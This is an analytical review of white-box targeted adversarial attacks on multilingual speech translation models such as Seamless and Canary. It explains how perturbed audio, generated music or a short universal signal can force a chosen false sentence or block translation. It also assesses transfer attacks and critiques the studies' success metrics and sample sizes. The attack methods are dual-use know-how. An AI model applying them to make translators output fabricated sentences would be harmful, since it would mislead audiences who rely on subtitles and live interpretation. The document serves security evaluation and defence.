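# Targeted adversarial attacks on multilingual speech translation: white-box methods and how they are evaluated

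## How speech translation models produce a sentence, and what a targeted attack changes

Speech translation turns speech in one language into text or speech in another. It is used to subtitle foreign videos and to interpret live at conferences. In a targeted adversarial attack, an attacker feeds the system audio that makes it output a sentence the attacker chose beforehand. For example, a speaker's remark about the weather could be subtitled as an insult to the audience. The attacker may add a faint signal to a real recording or generate the audio from scratch.

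Most of the evidence comes from two papers with overlapping authors. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) attacked two families of models, Meta's Seamless and NVIDIA's Canary, and tried to make them output sentences such as "Are you insane?" In *When Translators Refuse to Translate*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept the meaning of the speech but forced the output to stay in the speaker's own language. Both attacks influence which word the model picks next.

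### From a chain of models to a single network

Early systems were cascades of separate models. A speech recognition model transcribed the speech, a text translation model translated the transcript, and a speech synthesiser read the translation aloud if the user wanted audio. Engineers could tune each model separately, but errors passed from one model to the next. If the first model wrote "ship" when the speaker said "sheep", the second translated "ship". *Seamless* (2023), Meta's paper on the second generation of its models, also lists disk storage and computing time as drawbacks.

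End-to-end models merge recognition and translation into one network. *SeamlessM4T* (2023), the paper on Meta's first-generation model, acknowledged that end-to-end models then lagged well behind strong cascades of separate models, and aimed to close the gap.

A cascade produces a transcript in the source language, so an attacker can use an existing attack on speech recognition to plant a false transcript, which the translation model then translates. An end-to-end model has no such transcript, so the attacker has to manipulate the translation directly.

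### One token at a time

The speech encoder, one of the network's two main parts, converts the audio into a sequence of feature vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise short stretches of sound. *Less is More* (Puvvada, Żelasko and colleagues, 2024) reports that Canary measures the sound every 10 milliseconds and that its encoder then shortens the sequence by a factor of eight. This gives one vector per 80 milliseconds, or about 37 for a three-second remark.

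The text decoder then writes the translation as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Canary has 1,024 tokens for each language; the first SeamlessM4T has about 256,000 in all. With *x* for the audio, **h** for the features and *z* for tokens, Liu and colleagues write the process as

$$\mathbf{h} = \mathrm{SE}(x), \qquad P(z_m = z \mid \mathbf{h}, z^*_{<m}) = \mathrm{TD}(\mathbf{h}, z^*_{<m})_z, \qquad z^*_m = \arg\max_z P(z_m = z \mid \mathbf{h}, z^*_{<m})$$

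SE is the speech encoder and TD is the text decoder. At position *m*, the decoder takes the features and the tokens it has already generated, and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It adds the most likely token to the sentence and to the input for position *m* + 1, and repeats this until it outputs an end token. This kind of decoding is called autoregressive because each token depends on the ones the model generated before it.

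The loop starts with two tokens already in place, one that marks the beginning of the sequence and a language token that sets the output language. Canary's prompt also includes a token for the input language, which Seamless doesn't use. The encoder never receives the output language, so requests to translate the same audio into French and German start from identical features and differ only in the language token.

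Suppose an English speaker says "It's raining" and the user has asked for French. The table shows the decoder producing three tokens, first from the clean recording and then from a version that an attacker has altered to make the output *Il ment* ("He is lying"). The probabilities are invented, and each word is a single token to keep the table readable.

| Step | Already in place | Clean audio | Altered audio |
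|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start, French | "Il" (0.90) | "Il" (0.90) |
| 2 | start, French, "Il" | "pleut" (0.93), "ment" (0.001) | "ment" (0.80) |
| 3 | the same plus the second word | end (0.95) | end (0.95) |

The attacker alters the audio but leaves the model's weights and the language token unchanged. The altered audio yields different features, which make the model choose a different verb at step 2. The rest of the sentence must stay the same, including the end token, because the model would produce a different sentence if it continued past *ment*.

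The cross-entropy loss measures how close the audio is to producing the target sentence. It is the sum of the negative logarithms of each target token's probability, given the target tokens before it. The loss is about 7.1 on the clean recording, nearly all of it from the verb (assuming the end token would also have had probability 0.95 after *ment*), and about 0.4 on the altered one. Meta's engineers trained SeamlessM4T by adjusting its weights to lower the same loss, with the correct translation as the target. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the audio instead.

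The task is harder with several languages. Turning "It's raining" into "He is lying" changes only one word in French, but in German both words have to change, from *Es regnet* to *Er lügt*, and the same features have to produce both translations. Liu and colleagues therefore add up the loss over several output languages.

### Why attacking the text is enough for both families

Canary, which Puvvada and colleagues built for English, French, German and Spanish, outputs only text, so producing speech requires a separate synthesiser to read out the finished translation. In *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3*, Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues (2025) kept the encoder and token-by-token decoder design for a successor that covers 25 European languages.

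Seamless can produce translated speech as well as text. Its second-generation base model accepts about 100 spoken languages and outputs text in 96 and speech in 36. In the first pass, the text decoder writes the translation. In the second, another module turns the features used to produce that text into units, which are codes for short stretches of sound, and a vocoder converts the units into a waveform. According to *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024), the text translator is the only part of Seamless that works token by token.

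In both families, the words of the spoken output come from the text stage. Liu and colleagues conclude that an attacker can target the text and rely on the rest of the system to turn it into speech. That seems right, but they infer it from the architecture, and their main measures of success compare written sentences. The speech can differ from the text. *Seamless* reports that the first model's unit generator tended to truncate its output or invent material, which was one reason for replacing it. Such a fault would garble the attacker's sentence as readily as an ordinary translation.

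### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model make a mistake, usually while still looking or sounding ordinary to a person. For audio, the standard method is to add a perturbation δ to an original recording *x*, called the carrier, and give the model *x* + δ.

An untargeted attack aims at any wrong output, which is often of little use against speech systems. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, point out that an attacker gains little from making a system write "test sentense" for "test sentence". Untargeted attacks are even less useful against translation, because one sentence has many acceptable translations. Wu and colleagues tried one on SeamlessM4T v2 with 500 French and 500 German recordings, and counted a success whenever the first token of the English translation changed. By that measure, changing "Does your arm hurt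 you?" to "Is your arm hurting?" was a success, although the meaning is nearly the same. The translations before and after the attack had an average cosine similarity of about 0.70 for French and 0.71 for German, where 1 means that a model's representations of their meanings point in the same direction.

Wu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model captures meaning robustly, but requiring only a new first word is a very weak test of that, because a decoder can often express the same content with a different opening. The experiment doesn't show whether an attacker who specifies the whole sentence would fail.

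In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the output in advance, and the attack succeeds only if the model produces it. Deciding how closely the output must match is harder for translation than for speech recognition, where researchers can require the exact words.

The attacker's access to the model matters as much as the goal. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. For each of the roughly 16,000 numbers in a second of audio, the gradient gives the direction in which a tiny change would lower the loss. The attacker changes every number slightly in its direction, runs the model again, and repeats. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send in audio and read the output. *Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018) reports a targeted black-box attack with 87% success, but against a model that assigns a label to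 a clip, which is far less to control than a sentence. Liu and colleagues assume white-box access.

The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much each sample in the recording can change, as a fraction of the largest value the audio format can hold. In 16-bit audio, a budget of 0.01 allows a change of about 328 steps out of 32,768. Older papers often measure the perturbation in decibels relative to the loudest point of the original recording, so converting between the two scales requires knowing that peak. A perturbation that uses the whole budget of 0.01 is 20 decibels below the peak of a quiet clip that reaches a tenth of full scale, but 40 decibels below the peak of a clip that reaches full scale.

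### Where the method comes from

Targeted attacks on neural speech recognition became practical in 2018. The best earlier method, Houdini, could only reach phrases that sounded like the original. Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, an open speech recognition model, using 100 clips with ten incorrect target transcriptions each, and reached the exact target every time. The perturbations were on average 31 decibels quieter than the original audio. Carlini and Wagner also made DeepSpeech transcribe five-second clips of classical music as sentences, using louder perturbations that averaged 20 decibels below the music.

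Their loss came from the way DeepSpeech was built. That model cuts audio into 50 frames per second and outputs, for each frame, a probability for every letter, the space and a special blank. Training data does not record which frame holds which letter. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) gets around this by counting every possible alignment. A string of frame labels reduces to a phrase by merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks, so "a a b – – b" reduces to "abb". The probability of a phrase *p* is the sum over all alignments π that reduce to it:

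$$P(p \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \to p} \prod_i y^i_{\pi_i}$$

where $y^i_{\pi_i}$ is the probability of the label $\pi_i$ in frame *i*. The loss is the negative logarithm of this sum. Carlini and Wagner minimised it together with the size of the perturbation, then tightened the limit on loudness and started again from the last solution, until they could find no quieter one.

The CTC formula does not directly fit a token-by-token decoder. Canary and Seamless output probabilities for each position in the translated sentence, not for letters in each audio frame, and the number of positions has no fixed relation to the length of the audio. Each token also depends on the tokens before it, while CTC computes the probabilities for a frame without using the labels of earlier frames. Finally, CTC assumes that the text comes in the same order as the sounds. This is true of a transcript but often not of a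 translation, since German, for example, puts many verbs at the end.

*Domain-Adaptive ASR for Telephony AI Agents* (2026) sorts current speech recognition models into CTC models, transducers, and attention-based encoder-decoders, which include Canary. Transducers share the assumption about order, and *Fast Conformer with Linearly Scalable Attention for Efficient Speech Recognition* (2023) calls their loss generally unsuitable for translation for that reason. It also reports the surprising result that a transducer still scored 27.89 on English to German in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. A comparable model with a token-by-token decoder scored 31.0, so transducers are less suited to translation, but the mismatch is less absolute than the theory suggests.

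Liu and colleagues go too far when they say that token-by-token prediction makes existing attacks on end-to-end speech recognition ineffective. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, had already used plain cross-entropy to attack Lingvo, a speech recognition system with an encoder and an attention-based decoder. They reached the full target sentence in 1,000 cases out of 1,000. Wu and colleagues group Lingvo with the older recurrent networks, which fairly describes its decoder, but the same loss also works for a Transformer. The CTC loss does not carry over, but the rest of the procedure can stay the same when cross-entropy replaces it, and Wu and colleagues made this replacement for their test on SeamlessM4T v2.

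Carlini and Wagner refined their loss and reduced their perturbations to 38 decibels below the carrier, but the attack was then guaranteed to work only against greedy decoding, which takes the most likely option at each step. Against beam search, which keeps several candidates and compares them at the end, the output often moved closer to the target without matching it. Liu and colleagues' formula uses greedy decoding, but Puvvada and colleagues ran their main evaluations of Canary with beam search over five candidates. An attack that makes each target token only slightly more likely than the alternatives might therefore succeed under greedy decoding and fail under beam search.

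Targeted attacks on speech translation also build on earlier work on text translation. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023) changed written sentences so that a chosen keyword appeared in the translation. They succeeded for more than 75% of the sentences, a better rate than the earlier targeted method, Seq2Sick. Text is awkward to attack because words are discrete, so their method follows the gradient through the model's continuous representation of words and then projects the result back onto real words. Audio is effectively continuous, so an attacker can change every sample slightly. The decoder that produces the translation may be much the same for speech and text. For example, Meta built SeamlessM4T's decoder from a text translation model that it had already trained on nearly 100 languages.

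## What the attacker must know and control

The attacker needs the model's weights and a way to get the adversarial audio to the translator, even though someone else may control the recording, the microphone or the choice of output language. Liu and colleagues describe three scenarios: altering a recording that a platform will subtitle, generating music that the model translates as a chosen sentence, and playing such music into a room where a system translates live. Wu and colleagues add a universal attack, in which one prepared signal works on speech the attacker has no copy of. These attacks all assume white-box access but differ in their other requirements.

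| Attack | Audio the attacker needs first | Route to the model | Computing time | Intended harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered recording, chosen sentence | the exact recording | the video or audio file | not reported; once per recording | false sentence |
| Generated music | none | a video or podcast | not reported; once per piece | false sentence |
| Music in a room | none | a loudspeaker near the microphone | not reported; once per piece | false sentence |
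| Altered recording, no translation | the exact recording | the video or audio file | about a minute or more per recording | no usable translation |
| Universal signal | a collection of similar speech | a loudspeaker, just after the speaker stops | about 22 hours, once | no usable translation |

### Altering a recording

Suppose a video contains a three-second remark. The attacker computes a perturbation for those three seconds and puts the altered audio back into the video. On YouTube, the example Liu and colleagues use, automatic subtitles would show the attacker's sentence to anyone reading a translation, while the soundtrack is supposed to sound the same.

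The attacker computes the perturbation for a specific recording, so they need the file before the translator processes it. The person who uploads the video has the easiest access because they already have the file. Wu and colleagues also consider an attacker who intercepts an audio file on its way to the translator. The uploader may have the weakest motive, since someone who controls a video can often just add false subtitles. The attack makes more sense for someone who supplies a clip for others to publish, or who wants people to blame the platform's translator.

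The attacker may also lose control of the file after uploading it, because platforms often compress audio. In Liu and colleagues' tests, MP3 compression alone reduced the number of successful attacks from 52 out of 60 to 27.

The attacker may also not know the output language, since the viewer may choose it long after the attacker has finished. Liu and colleagues' procedure takes a list of attack languages and a translation of the target sentence into each, then adjusts the perturbation until the model outputs all of those translations or the iterations run out. The attack succeeds less often when the output language is not on the list. With English as the only attack language and a budget of 0.1, it succeeded 52 times out of 60 when the output was English, but only 14 times out of 60 when it was Italian.

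The input language matters much less, even for Canary, whose prompt includes it. Liu and colleagues report that the setting had little influence in preliminary tests, so they kept it set to English for their music experiments.

### Music in a file or in a room

The music attack requires a second model but no starting recording. Liu and colleagues use a diffusion model, which turns random noise into music over a series of steps. They compute gradients through both the translator and the diffusion model, so the attacker needs the weights of both. They then adjust the starting noise and the parts of the diffusion model that encode chords and beat. They don't apply a perturbation budget because there is no original recording for a listener to compare the result with.

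An attacker can put the same piece of music into many videos or podcasts. Liu and colleagues say this takes much less work than altering each recording separately. That is plausible, but they don't report how long either method takes, and a piece of music may take much longer to optimise than a short perturbation. Each piece also carries only one target sentence.

In the basic procedure, the model receives only the music. Podcast music often plays under someone's voice, so an attacker might have to find a passage where nobody is talking. When optimising the version meant for loudspeakers, however, Liu and colleagues overlay speech from audiobooks, add a little noise and simulate echoes with acoustic measurements from a public database. Using the database means the attacker doesn't have to visit the room to measure its acoustics.

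The attacker still needs a loudspeaker close enough to the microphone. Liu and colleagues say the audio should work through any microphone, but they tested two recording devices, half a metre from the loudspeaker in one small room. The attack succeeded about half the time. The attacker also has to prepare the sentence before knowing what people will say. "Shame on you" suits this because it is offensive at almost any point in a meeting, while a false figure in a budget presentation would need much better timing.

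### Preparing one signal for unknown speech

An attacker has no time to run a new optimisation on live speech. Wu and colleagues needed an average of 61 seconds to alter a recording so that Seamless Expressive, one of Meta's models, would leave it untranslated. In a separate comparison on French recordings, their attack took 2.7 minutes on average. They ran their experiments on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Faster hardware would shorten these times, but the attacker would still need the whole sentence before starting.

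The universal attack does its computation in advance. Wu and colleagues trained a one-second signal on one set of recordings and tested it on others. One pass through 1,877 recordings took about 45 minutes, so their default of 30 passes would take about 22 hours. The attacker can then reuse the signal without further computation.

Even a universal signal is trained for fixed input and output languages, and the attacker needs training speech that resembles the victim's. A signal trained on TED talks worked on fewer than 7% of the recordings from Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' own recordings, which often have worse sound quality.

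The attacker also has to time the playback. Wu and colleagues play the signal after the speaker finishes but while the system is still recording. The signal can still affect the whole translation because the models they tested encode the complete recording before the decoder produces the first word.

A system that starts translating mid-sentence would behave differently, because part of the translation would already be on the screen when the signal arrived. Meta has built a streaming version of Seamless that works this way, but neither team attacked it. This is a significant gap, because both teams describe live conversations or meetings as a setting. The loudspeaker tests show that adversarial audio can still work after travelling through a room, but not how it affects a translator that commits to its output while people are still talking.

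### False sentences and missing translations

Liu and colleagues' attacks harm the integrity of the translation, so the reader gets a fluent sentence that nobody said. Wu and colleagues attack availability, so the user gets no usable translation. In what they call an untranslation attack, a German viewer who asks for subtitles on an English video gets English subtitles instead.

The viewer will notice English subtitles immediately, though they may blame a bug. A false German sentence looks like any other subtitle, and the people most likely to catch it understand both languages and so need the translation least. The integrity attack can therefore do more damage before anyone reacts. Wu and colleagues worry more about lost trust in the translation service, which seems right for repeated failures but less so for a single sentence.

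In the availability attack, the attacker doesn't have to choose or translate a sentence, because the target is the model's own transcript of the speech in the original language. Wu and colleagues found that the models already give these source-language words a fairly high score even when the user has asked for a translation, so the perturbation doesn't have to raise their scores as much.

An attacker with a loudspeaker could also stop a translation much more simply, by playing loud noise while the victim speaks. In Wu and colleagues' room test, the attack signal worked best at 70 decibels, when people were talking at about 60, so it was easy to notice. Its main advantage over noise is that it lasts one second and people in the room can still hear what the speaker says.

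### Who has the weights

The white-box assumption is easy to meet for Seamless and Canary because Meta and NVIDIA publish the weights, so an attacker can download them and compute gradients. If a translation service ran one of these models unchanged, the attacker could prepare the audio offline as the researchers did. The attacker would still have to deliver the audio and overcome any processing the service applies to it.

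Neither team identifies such a service. Liu and colleagues don't say which model translates YouTube's subtitles, and they don't report sending adversarial audio to the platform. Wu and colleagues describe their targets as "real-world speech translation systems", but they tested the published models on their own hardware. They shared their findings with Meta. Neither team reports a test on a commercial translator or any use of such an attack outside research.

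Some deployments would fall between full access and none. If a company fine-tunes an open model on its own data, the attacker would have the original weights but not those of the model in use. A phone or pair of earbuds that translates offline has to store the weights locally, and a skilled attacker might extract them, depending on how well the manufacturer protects them. Liu, Wu and their colleagues tested neither case.

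An attacker without the weights has two main options, which *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) calls query-based and transfer-based attacks. A query-based attacker adjusts the audio after each output and tries again. Liu and colleagues note that such attacks on speech recognition often need many requests, which cost money and may alert the provider. They mention ALIF, which uses a speech synthesiser to make attacks on commercial speech recognition cheaper, but they don't try a similar method on translation.

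A transfer-based attacker optimises the audio on a different model, called a surrogate, and hopes that it also works on the target. This could seriously threaten commercial translation systems, because the attacker would need to send them few or no requests before the attack.

### Repeating an attack and transferring a file

Liu and colleagues attacked four Seamless models and Canary, and concluded that the weakness is systemic. With English output and a budget of 0.1, their attacks on the Seamless models succeeded in 49 to 57 of 60 cases, depending on the model. However, they treated each model as a new white-box target and reran the optimisation with that model's gradients.

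This is good evidence that the method works on several models when the attacker has the weights of each. It doesn't show whether an audio file made for Seamless Large would also fool Canary, and Liu and colleagues report no such test. By "transfer", they mean transfer between the output languages of a single model. They already had adversarial files for five models, so they could have tested each file on the other four.

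Cox and Bunzel describe transfer between models as generally high, but their evidence comes mostly from image classifiers, and they run no experiments on speech. Drawing on earlier work, they explain transfer by three factors: how strongly the target's output reacts to small changes in the input, how closely the surrogate's gradients align with the target's, and how much the loss that the attacker optimises varies. If two models' gradients point in similar directions, a change to the input that raises one model's error tends to raise the other's.

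The best evidence for speech comes from Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*. A speech tokenizer is the front end that turns sound into features or discrete codes, which a language model then processes. Their attack, T-SemAttack, uses several surrogate front ends and needs no access to the target's weights or gradients. In simplified form, it looks for a perturbation δ that solves

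$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{CosSim}\big(f_k(x),\, f_k(x+\delta)\big), \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where $f_k(x)$ stands for the features that surrogate *k* computes from the original recording. Lowering the sum of these cosine similarities pushes the features of the original and the altered recording apart in all the surrogates at once. Two further terms in the full objective penalise loud and audible perturbations. The surrogates include HuBERT, the encoder of the speech recognition model Whisper, and a tokenizer from a speech synthesis system. The fourth is a standard set of acoustic measurements that involves no neural network.

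This attack is untargeted. Zhang and colleagues measure its effect with the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. The rate can exceed 100% if the system adds enough words. The table gives the rates for seven speech recognition systems that the attack had not used as surrogates. The first three are commercial, and the other four are open models. The random noise was slightly louder than the adversarial perturbation.

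| System | English, clean | English, random noise | English, attacked | Chinese, clean | Chinese, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iFlytek | 3.6% | 3.8% | 49.6% | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Doubao | 3.5% | 3.7% | 20.0% | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini-transcribe | 2.2% | 6.7% | 46.1% | 3.0% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 2.4% | 2.6% | 27.4% | 0.8% | 18.8% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 2.2% | 2.7% | 63.6% | 1.5% | 144.6% |
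| FireRed-ASR | 2.0% | 2.9% | 33.5% | 1.8% | 19.3% |
| Fun-ASR | 1.9% | 2.5% | 43.7% | 0.6% | 29.0% |

These effects are large enough to make it hard to argue that hiding a speech system's weights is a sufficient defence. They are also uneven, and Doubao still transcribed most of the Chinese speech correctly. Zhang and colleagues give an average word error rate of 61% for the English test, but that figure includes HuBERT and Whisper, whose encoders they had used as surrogates. Across the seven systems in the table, the average is about 41%. An earlier transferable attack, AudioShield, caused Doubao to make more errors on the Chinese recordings, with a word error rate of 30%, but it distorted the audio much more heavily.

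The attack also affected models that do more than transcribe. Gemini 3 Flash had a word error rate of 81% on Chinese speech. On 100 questions about audio clips, the average score a language model judge gave Gemini's answers fell from 7.81 to 5.89.

With this access, the attack used a noise budget of about 0.03, three times the default that Wu and colleagues used for altering individual recordings. Zhang and colleagues aim to keep the audio usable and do not claim that the noise will go unnoticed. Each second of speech took about 22 seconds to process, so they present the method as an offline attack on existing recordings.

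To find out why the perturbations transfer, Zhang and colleagues compared the surrogates' gradients on 30 samples and extracted the direction they most shared. A perturbation along that direction alone gave HuBERT a word error rate of 155%, compared with 192% for the full attack and 26% for the attack with the shared part removed. This is consistent with the explanation that perturbations transfer because the models' gradients align. However, HuBERT was itself one of the surrogates, so the experiment is weaker evidence about systems outside that group.

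Much of this probably applies to cascaded speech translation, because if the recogniser gets half of the words wrong, the text translator has little chance of recovering the meaning. The same kind of perturbation might also disrupt an end-to-end translator, which depends on a speech encoder too. Both points are inferences, since Zhang and colleagues tested transcription and question answering, not translation. Both also concern attacks on availability, in which the attacker doesn't choose what the system outputs.

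Making a hidden model output a chosen sentence is much harder. A perturbation that turns *Il pleut* into *Il ment* is fitted to one decoder. Another model has different features and a different vocabulary, so the same perturbation could easily produce a third sentence. Zhang and colleagues would count that as a success, but Liu and colleagues would count it as a failure.

Cox and Bunzel suggest choosing surrogates for a transfer test by centered kernel alignment, a score between 0 and 1 that measures how similarly two networks respond to the same inputs. The tester would then attack the target through at least one similar and one dissimilar surrogate. They report no experiments, and their suggested thresholds come from image models, but the method would be easy to adapt. For a test on Seamless Large, Seamless Medium looks like a natural similar surrogate and Canary a natural dissimilar one,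 though someone would have to measure the scores to confirm that.

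## How success is measured across languages

A success rate such as 52 out of 60 shows how often the translation carried the attacker's meaning. Liu and colleagues judged this by scoring each output automatically against the target sentence, rather than having people read it, and set a minimum score for success. Any sensible minimum gives the same count when the model repeats the target word for word, but the count depends heavily on the minimum when the output is looser, as it often is in languages the attack was not optimised for.

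### Why counting words fails

Researchers usually score speech recognition by word error rate. Suppose the target is "Shame on you" and the model outputs "You should be ashamed of yourself". Changing the three target words into these six takes three replacements and three additions, so the word error rate is 6/3, or 200%. The output "Shame on me" needs only one replacement and scores 33%, although it turns the insult into an apology. Liu and colleagues are clearly right to reject word error rate because of the first example.

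Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* that BLEU relies on exact word matches and so misses synonyms and different forms of the same word.

An exact match with the target sentence would be a simple measure of success. Liu and colleagues already use that test to decide when the optimisation can stop early, but they don't report how often this happened. That number would be a useful lower bound on success, because it needs no judgement about paraphrases.

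### ESIM and NSCORE

ESIM is the similarity between the embeddings of the output and the target. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a sentence's meaning. Liu and colleagues cite Sentence-BERT, a version of the language model BERT whose training places sentences with similar meanings close together. The usual comparison is cosine similarity. With *o* for the output, *t* for the target and *e* for the embedding, this is

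$$\mathrm{ESIM}(o,t) = \frac{e(o)\cdot e(t)}{\lVert e(o)\rVert\,\lVert e(t)\rVert}$$

Identical sentences score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0.

NSCORE comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. A typical inference model assigns probabilities to three labels: the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. NSCORE is the model's score for whether the output implies the target. Unlike ESIM, it depends on the order of the two sentences. "You make me sick and I'm leaving" implies "You make me sick", but the reverse isn't true, so an output can add material to the target and still score well.

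The two measures fail in different cases. Embeddings often place "You are insane" close to "You are not insane" because the sentences share a topic and most of their words, while an inference model should detect the contradiction. But inference is a poor fit for most of the targets in this study, because only "You make me sick" is a statement that another sentence could imply in the ordinary sense. "Are you insane?" and "Who do you think you're talking to?" are questions, "Don't waste my time anymore" is a command, and "Shame on you" is an exclamation.

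Liu and colleagues publish scores for four pairs of sentences:

| Sentence | Relation to the target | ESIM | NSCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have you no shame? | paraphrase of "Shame on you" | 0.5644 | 0.6581 |
| The bus is running late today. | unrelated to "Shame on you" | 0.0492 | 0.0077 |
| You revolt me. | paraphrase of "You make me sick" | 0.7134 | 0.4215 |
| We need to buy more coffee. | unrelated to "You make me sick" | 0.0942 | 0.0072 |

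Both measures separate the paraphrases from the unrelated sentences by a wide margin, though they give different results for which paraphrase is closer to its target. However, a remark about a late bus is easy to reject. A harder test would use "Shame on me" or "You make me laugh", which share most of the target's words but mean something else. A partly successful attack is much more likely to produce sentences like these.

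### Where the pass mark comes from

To set the minimum, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for six paraphrases of each target. For "You make me sick" these included "You disgust me", "You turn my stomach" and "I find you sickening". They scored each paraphrase $p_i$ against the target and took the lowest value on each measure as the pass mark:

$$\Gamma_e = \min_{1\le i\le 6}\mathrm{ESIM}(p_i,t), \qquad \Gamma_n = \min_{1\le i\le 6}\mathrm{NSCORE}(p_i,t)$$

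Suppose "Have you no shame?" were the lowest-scoring of the six paraphrases of "Shame on you" on both measures. The pass marks would be its scores, 0.5644 for ESIM and 0.6581 for NSCORE, and the sentence about the bus would fail both. Now suppose GPT-4 had also generated "How could you?", which scored 0.30 on ESIM (an invented figure). The ESIM pass mark would drop to 0.30, and every output scoring between 0.30 and 0.5644 would change from a failure to a success on that measure, even though the other paraphrases had not changed.

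The pass mark is set at the minimum because the measure shouldn't reject a sentence that GPT-4 treats as equivalent to the target. But this makes the mark depend entirely on the lowest-scoring paraphrase. The mark also tends to fall as the number of paraphrases grows. If their scores were spread evenly between 0.4 and 1, the lowest of six would average about 0.49 and the lowest of twenty about 0.43. Asking GPT-4 for the paraphrases again could also change the mark.

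Liu and colleagues don't publish the thresholds an output must meet to count as a success, so readers can't work out how the success rates would change under stricter ones. They also don't say whether an output has to meet both thresholds or only one.

In one test on Canary, with English and French as attack languages and a budget of 0.01, four of ten Spanish outputs counted as successes. The average NSCORE of all ten was 0.0645, so the four successes averaged at most about 0.16, even if the six failures scored zero. If outputs had to pass both thresholds, the NSCORE thresholds for those four cases were therefore very low, well below the 0.42 that "You revolt me" received. If one threshold was enough, the four outputs may have passed on ESIM alone. Either way, NSCORE did little to keep weak outputs out of the count.

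### Scoring outputs that are not in English

The targets start as English sentences, but the outputs may be in any of six languages. Liu and colleagues don't state how they compared a Mandarin output, for example, with the target "Are you insane?" They could have translated the output back into English, or compared it with a Mandarin translation of the target.

It seems more likely that sentences were compared within each language than that every output was compared with the original English. In several groups of ten cases the average ESIM is exactly 1.0000, so the outputs must have matched the reference sentences almost perfectly. The average NSCORE in those groups is 0.9846 for English, 0.9851 for French, 0.9859 for Mandarin and 0.9848 for Spanish. Comparing every output with the original English sentences should have given 0.9846 for all four languages. The differences are tiny, but they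 are what one would expect from comparing sentences within each language. The GPT-4 prompt also asked for paraphrases "while keeping the language the same", which suggests separate pass marks for each language, although the published example is in English.

Sentence-BERT and RoBERTa, the model cited for NSCORE, were both originally English models. Liu and colleagues may well have used multilingual versions, but they don't name the exact models. A match score of 1 doesn't show that the model was multilingual, since even an English-only model gives two identical Mandarin sentences the same embedding. An English-only model's scores would be least reliable for paraphrases, whose success depends most on the pass mark.

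The reference translation chosen for the target can also distort the score. German has an informal and a formal "you", so "Are you insane?" has at least two correct translations. "You make me sick" could become the literal *Du machst mich krank* or the more idiomatic *Du widerst mich an*. If the reference is the literal version, an output that a German reader would recognize as the intended insult may score lower than a clumsy one.

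### When the averages and the success rate disagree

When English is the only attack language, German outputs score lower than Mandarin outputs on both measures, but more of them count as successes. The table shows the results for Seamless Large, with each count out of 60.

| Budget | German: ESIM | German: NSCORE | German: successes | Mandarin: ESIM | Mandarin: NSCORE | Mandarin: successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
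| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 27 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 27 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 12 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 10 |

One language can have a higher average score than another but a lower success rate, so such a result isn't necessarily a mistake. For example, take ten outputs in each language and a pass mark of 0.45. If five German outputs score 0.50 and five score 0.10, the average is 0.30 and five succeed. If four Mandarin outputs score 0.90 and six score 0.05, the average is higher, at 0.39, but only four succeed. In this example, the attack on Mandarin works less often but comes closer to the exact target when it does. A success rate doesn't reflect how far an output is above the mark, while an average mixes near misses with complete failures.

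Different pass marks for each language could produce the same pattern. If GPT-4 wrote one unusual German paraphrase, German outputs would pass more easily than Mandarin ones of the same quality. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Chance may also explain part of the gap. If the 60 German and 60 Mandarin cases were independent samples, a gap as large as 27 against 19 would arise more than one time in ten without any real difference. The gap has the same direction at all three budgets, but those tests reuse the same recordings and target sentences, so they aren't independent.

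The success rates are not enough to conclude that German is easier to reach than Mandarin. Plotting all the scores with the pass marks drawn in would help. Liu and colleagues plot the distributions of ESIM and NSCORE for Spanish, but German most needs such a plot at a budget of 0.1, where it has the lowest averages of the five languages other than English but the second-highest success count.

### What sixty cases can show

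The 60 cases pair each of 12 recordings with each of five target sentences. Liu and colleagues took one recording from each of two speakers in each of six languages (English, Mandarin, German, French, Italian and Spanish). Each target accounts for 12 of the 60 cases, so if the attack always failed on one target, the success rate could not exceed 80%.

The uncertainty in a success rate is commonly expressed as a Wilson interval, a range of underlying rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. For 52 successes out of 60, the 95% interval runs from about 76% to 93%. This calculation assumes that the cases are independent, but they are not. If results for the same target had a correlation of 0.2, again an invented figure, a standard correction would divide the sample size by 1 + (12 − 1) × 0.2 = 3.2. The 60 cases would then carry about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the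 interval would widen to roughly 65% to 96%. This correction still does not account for the recordings that cases share.

Many of the finer comparisons use only ten cases. Nine successes out of ten give a confidence interval from about 60% to 98%, and even ten out of ten is compatible with an underlying rate of 72%. All the perturbation results for Canary have this sample size, as do the digital music tests, although those use ten different targets. The loudspeaker tests have 60 cases per output language, but these come from playing six pieces of music repeatedly, so the results measure how consistently those six pieces work more than how often a new piece would.

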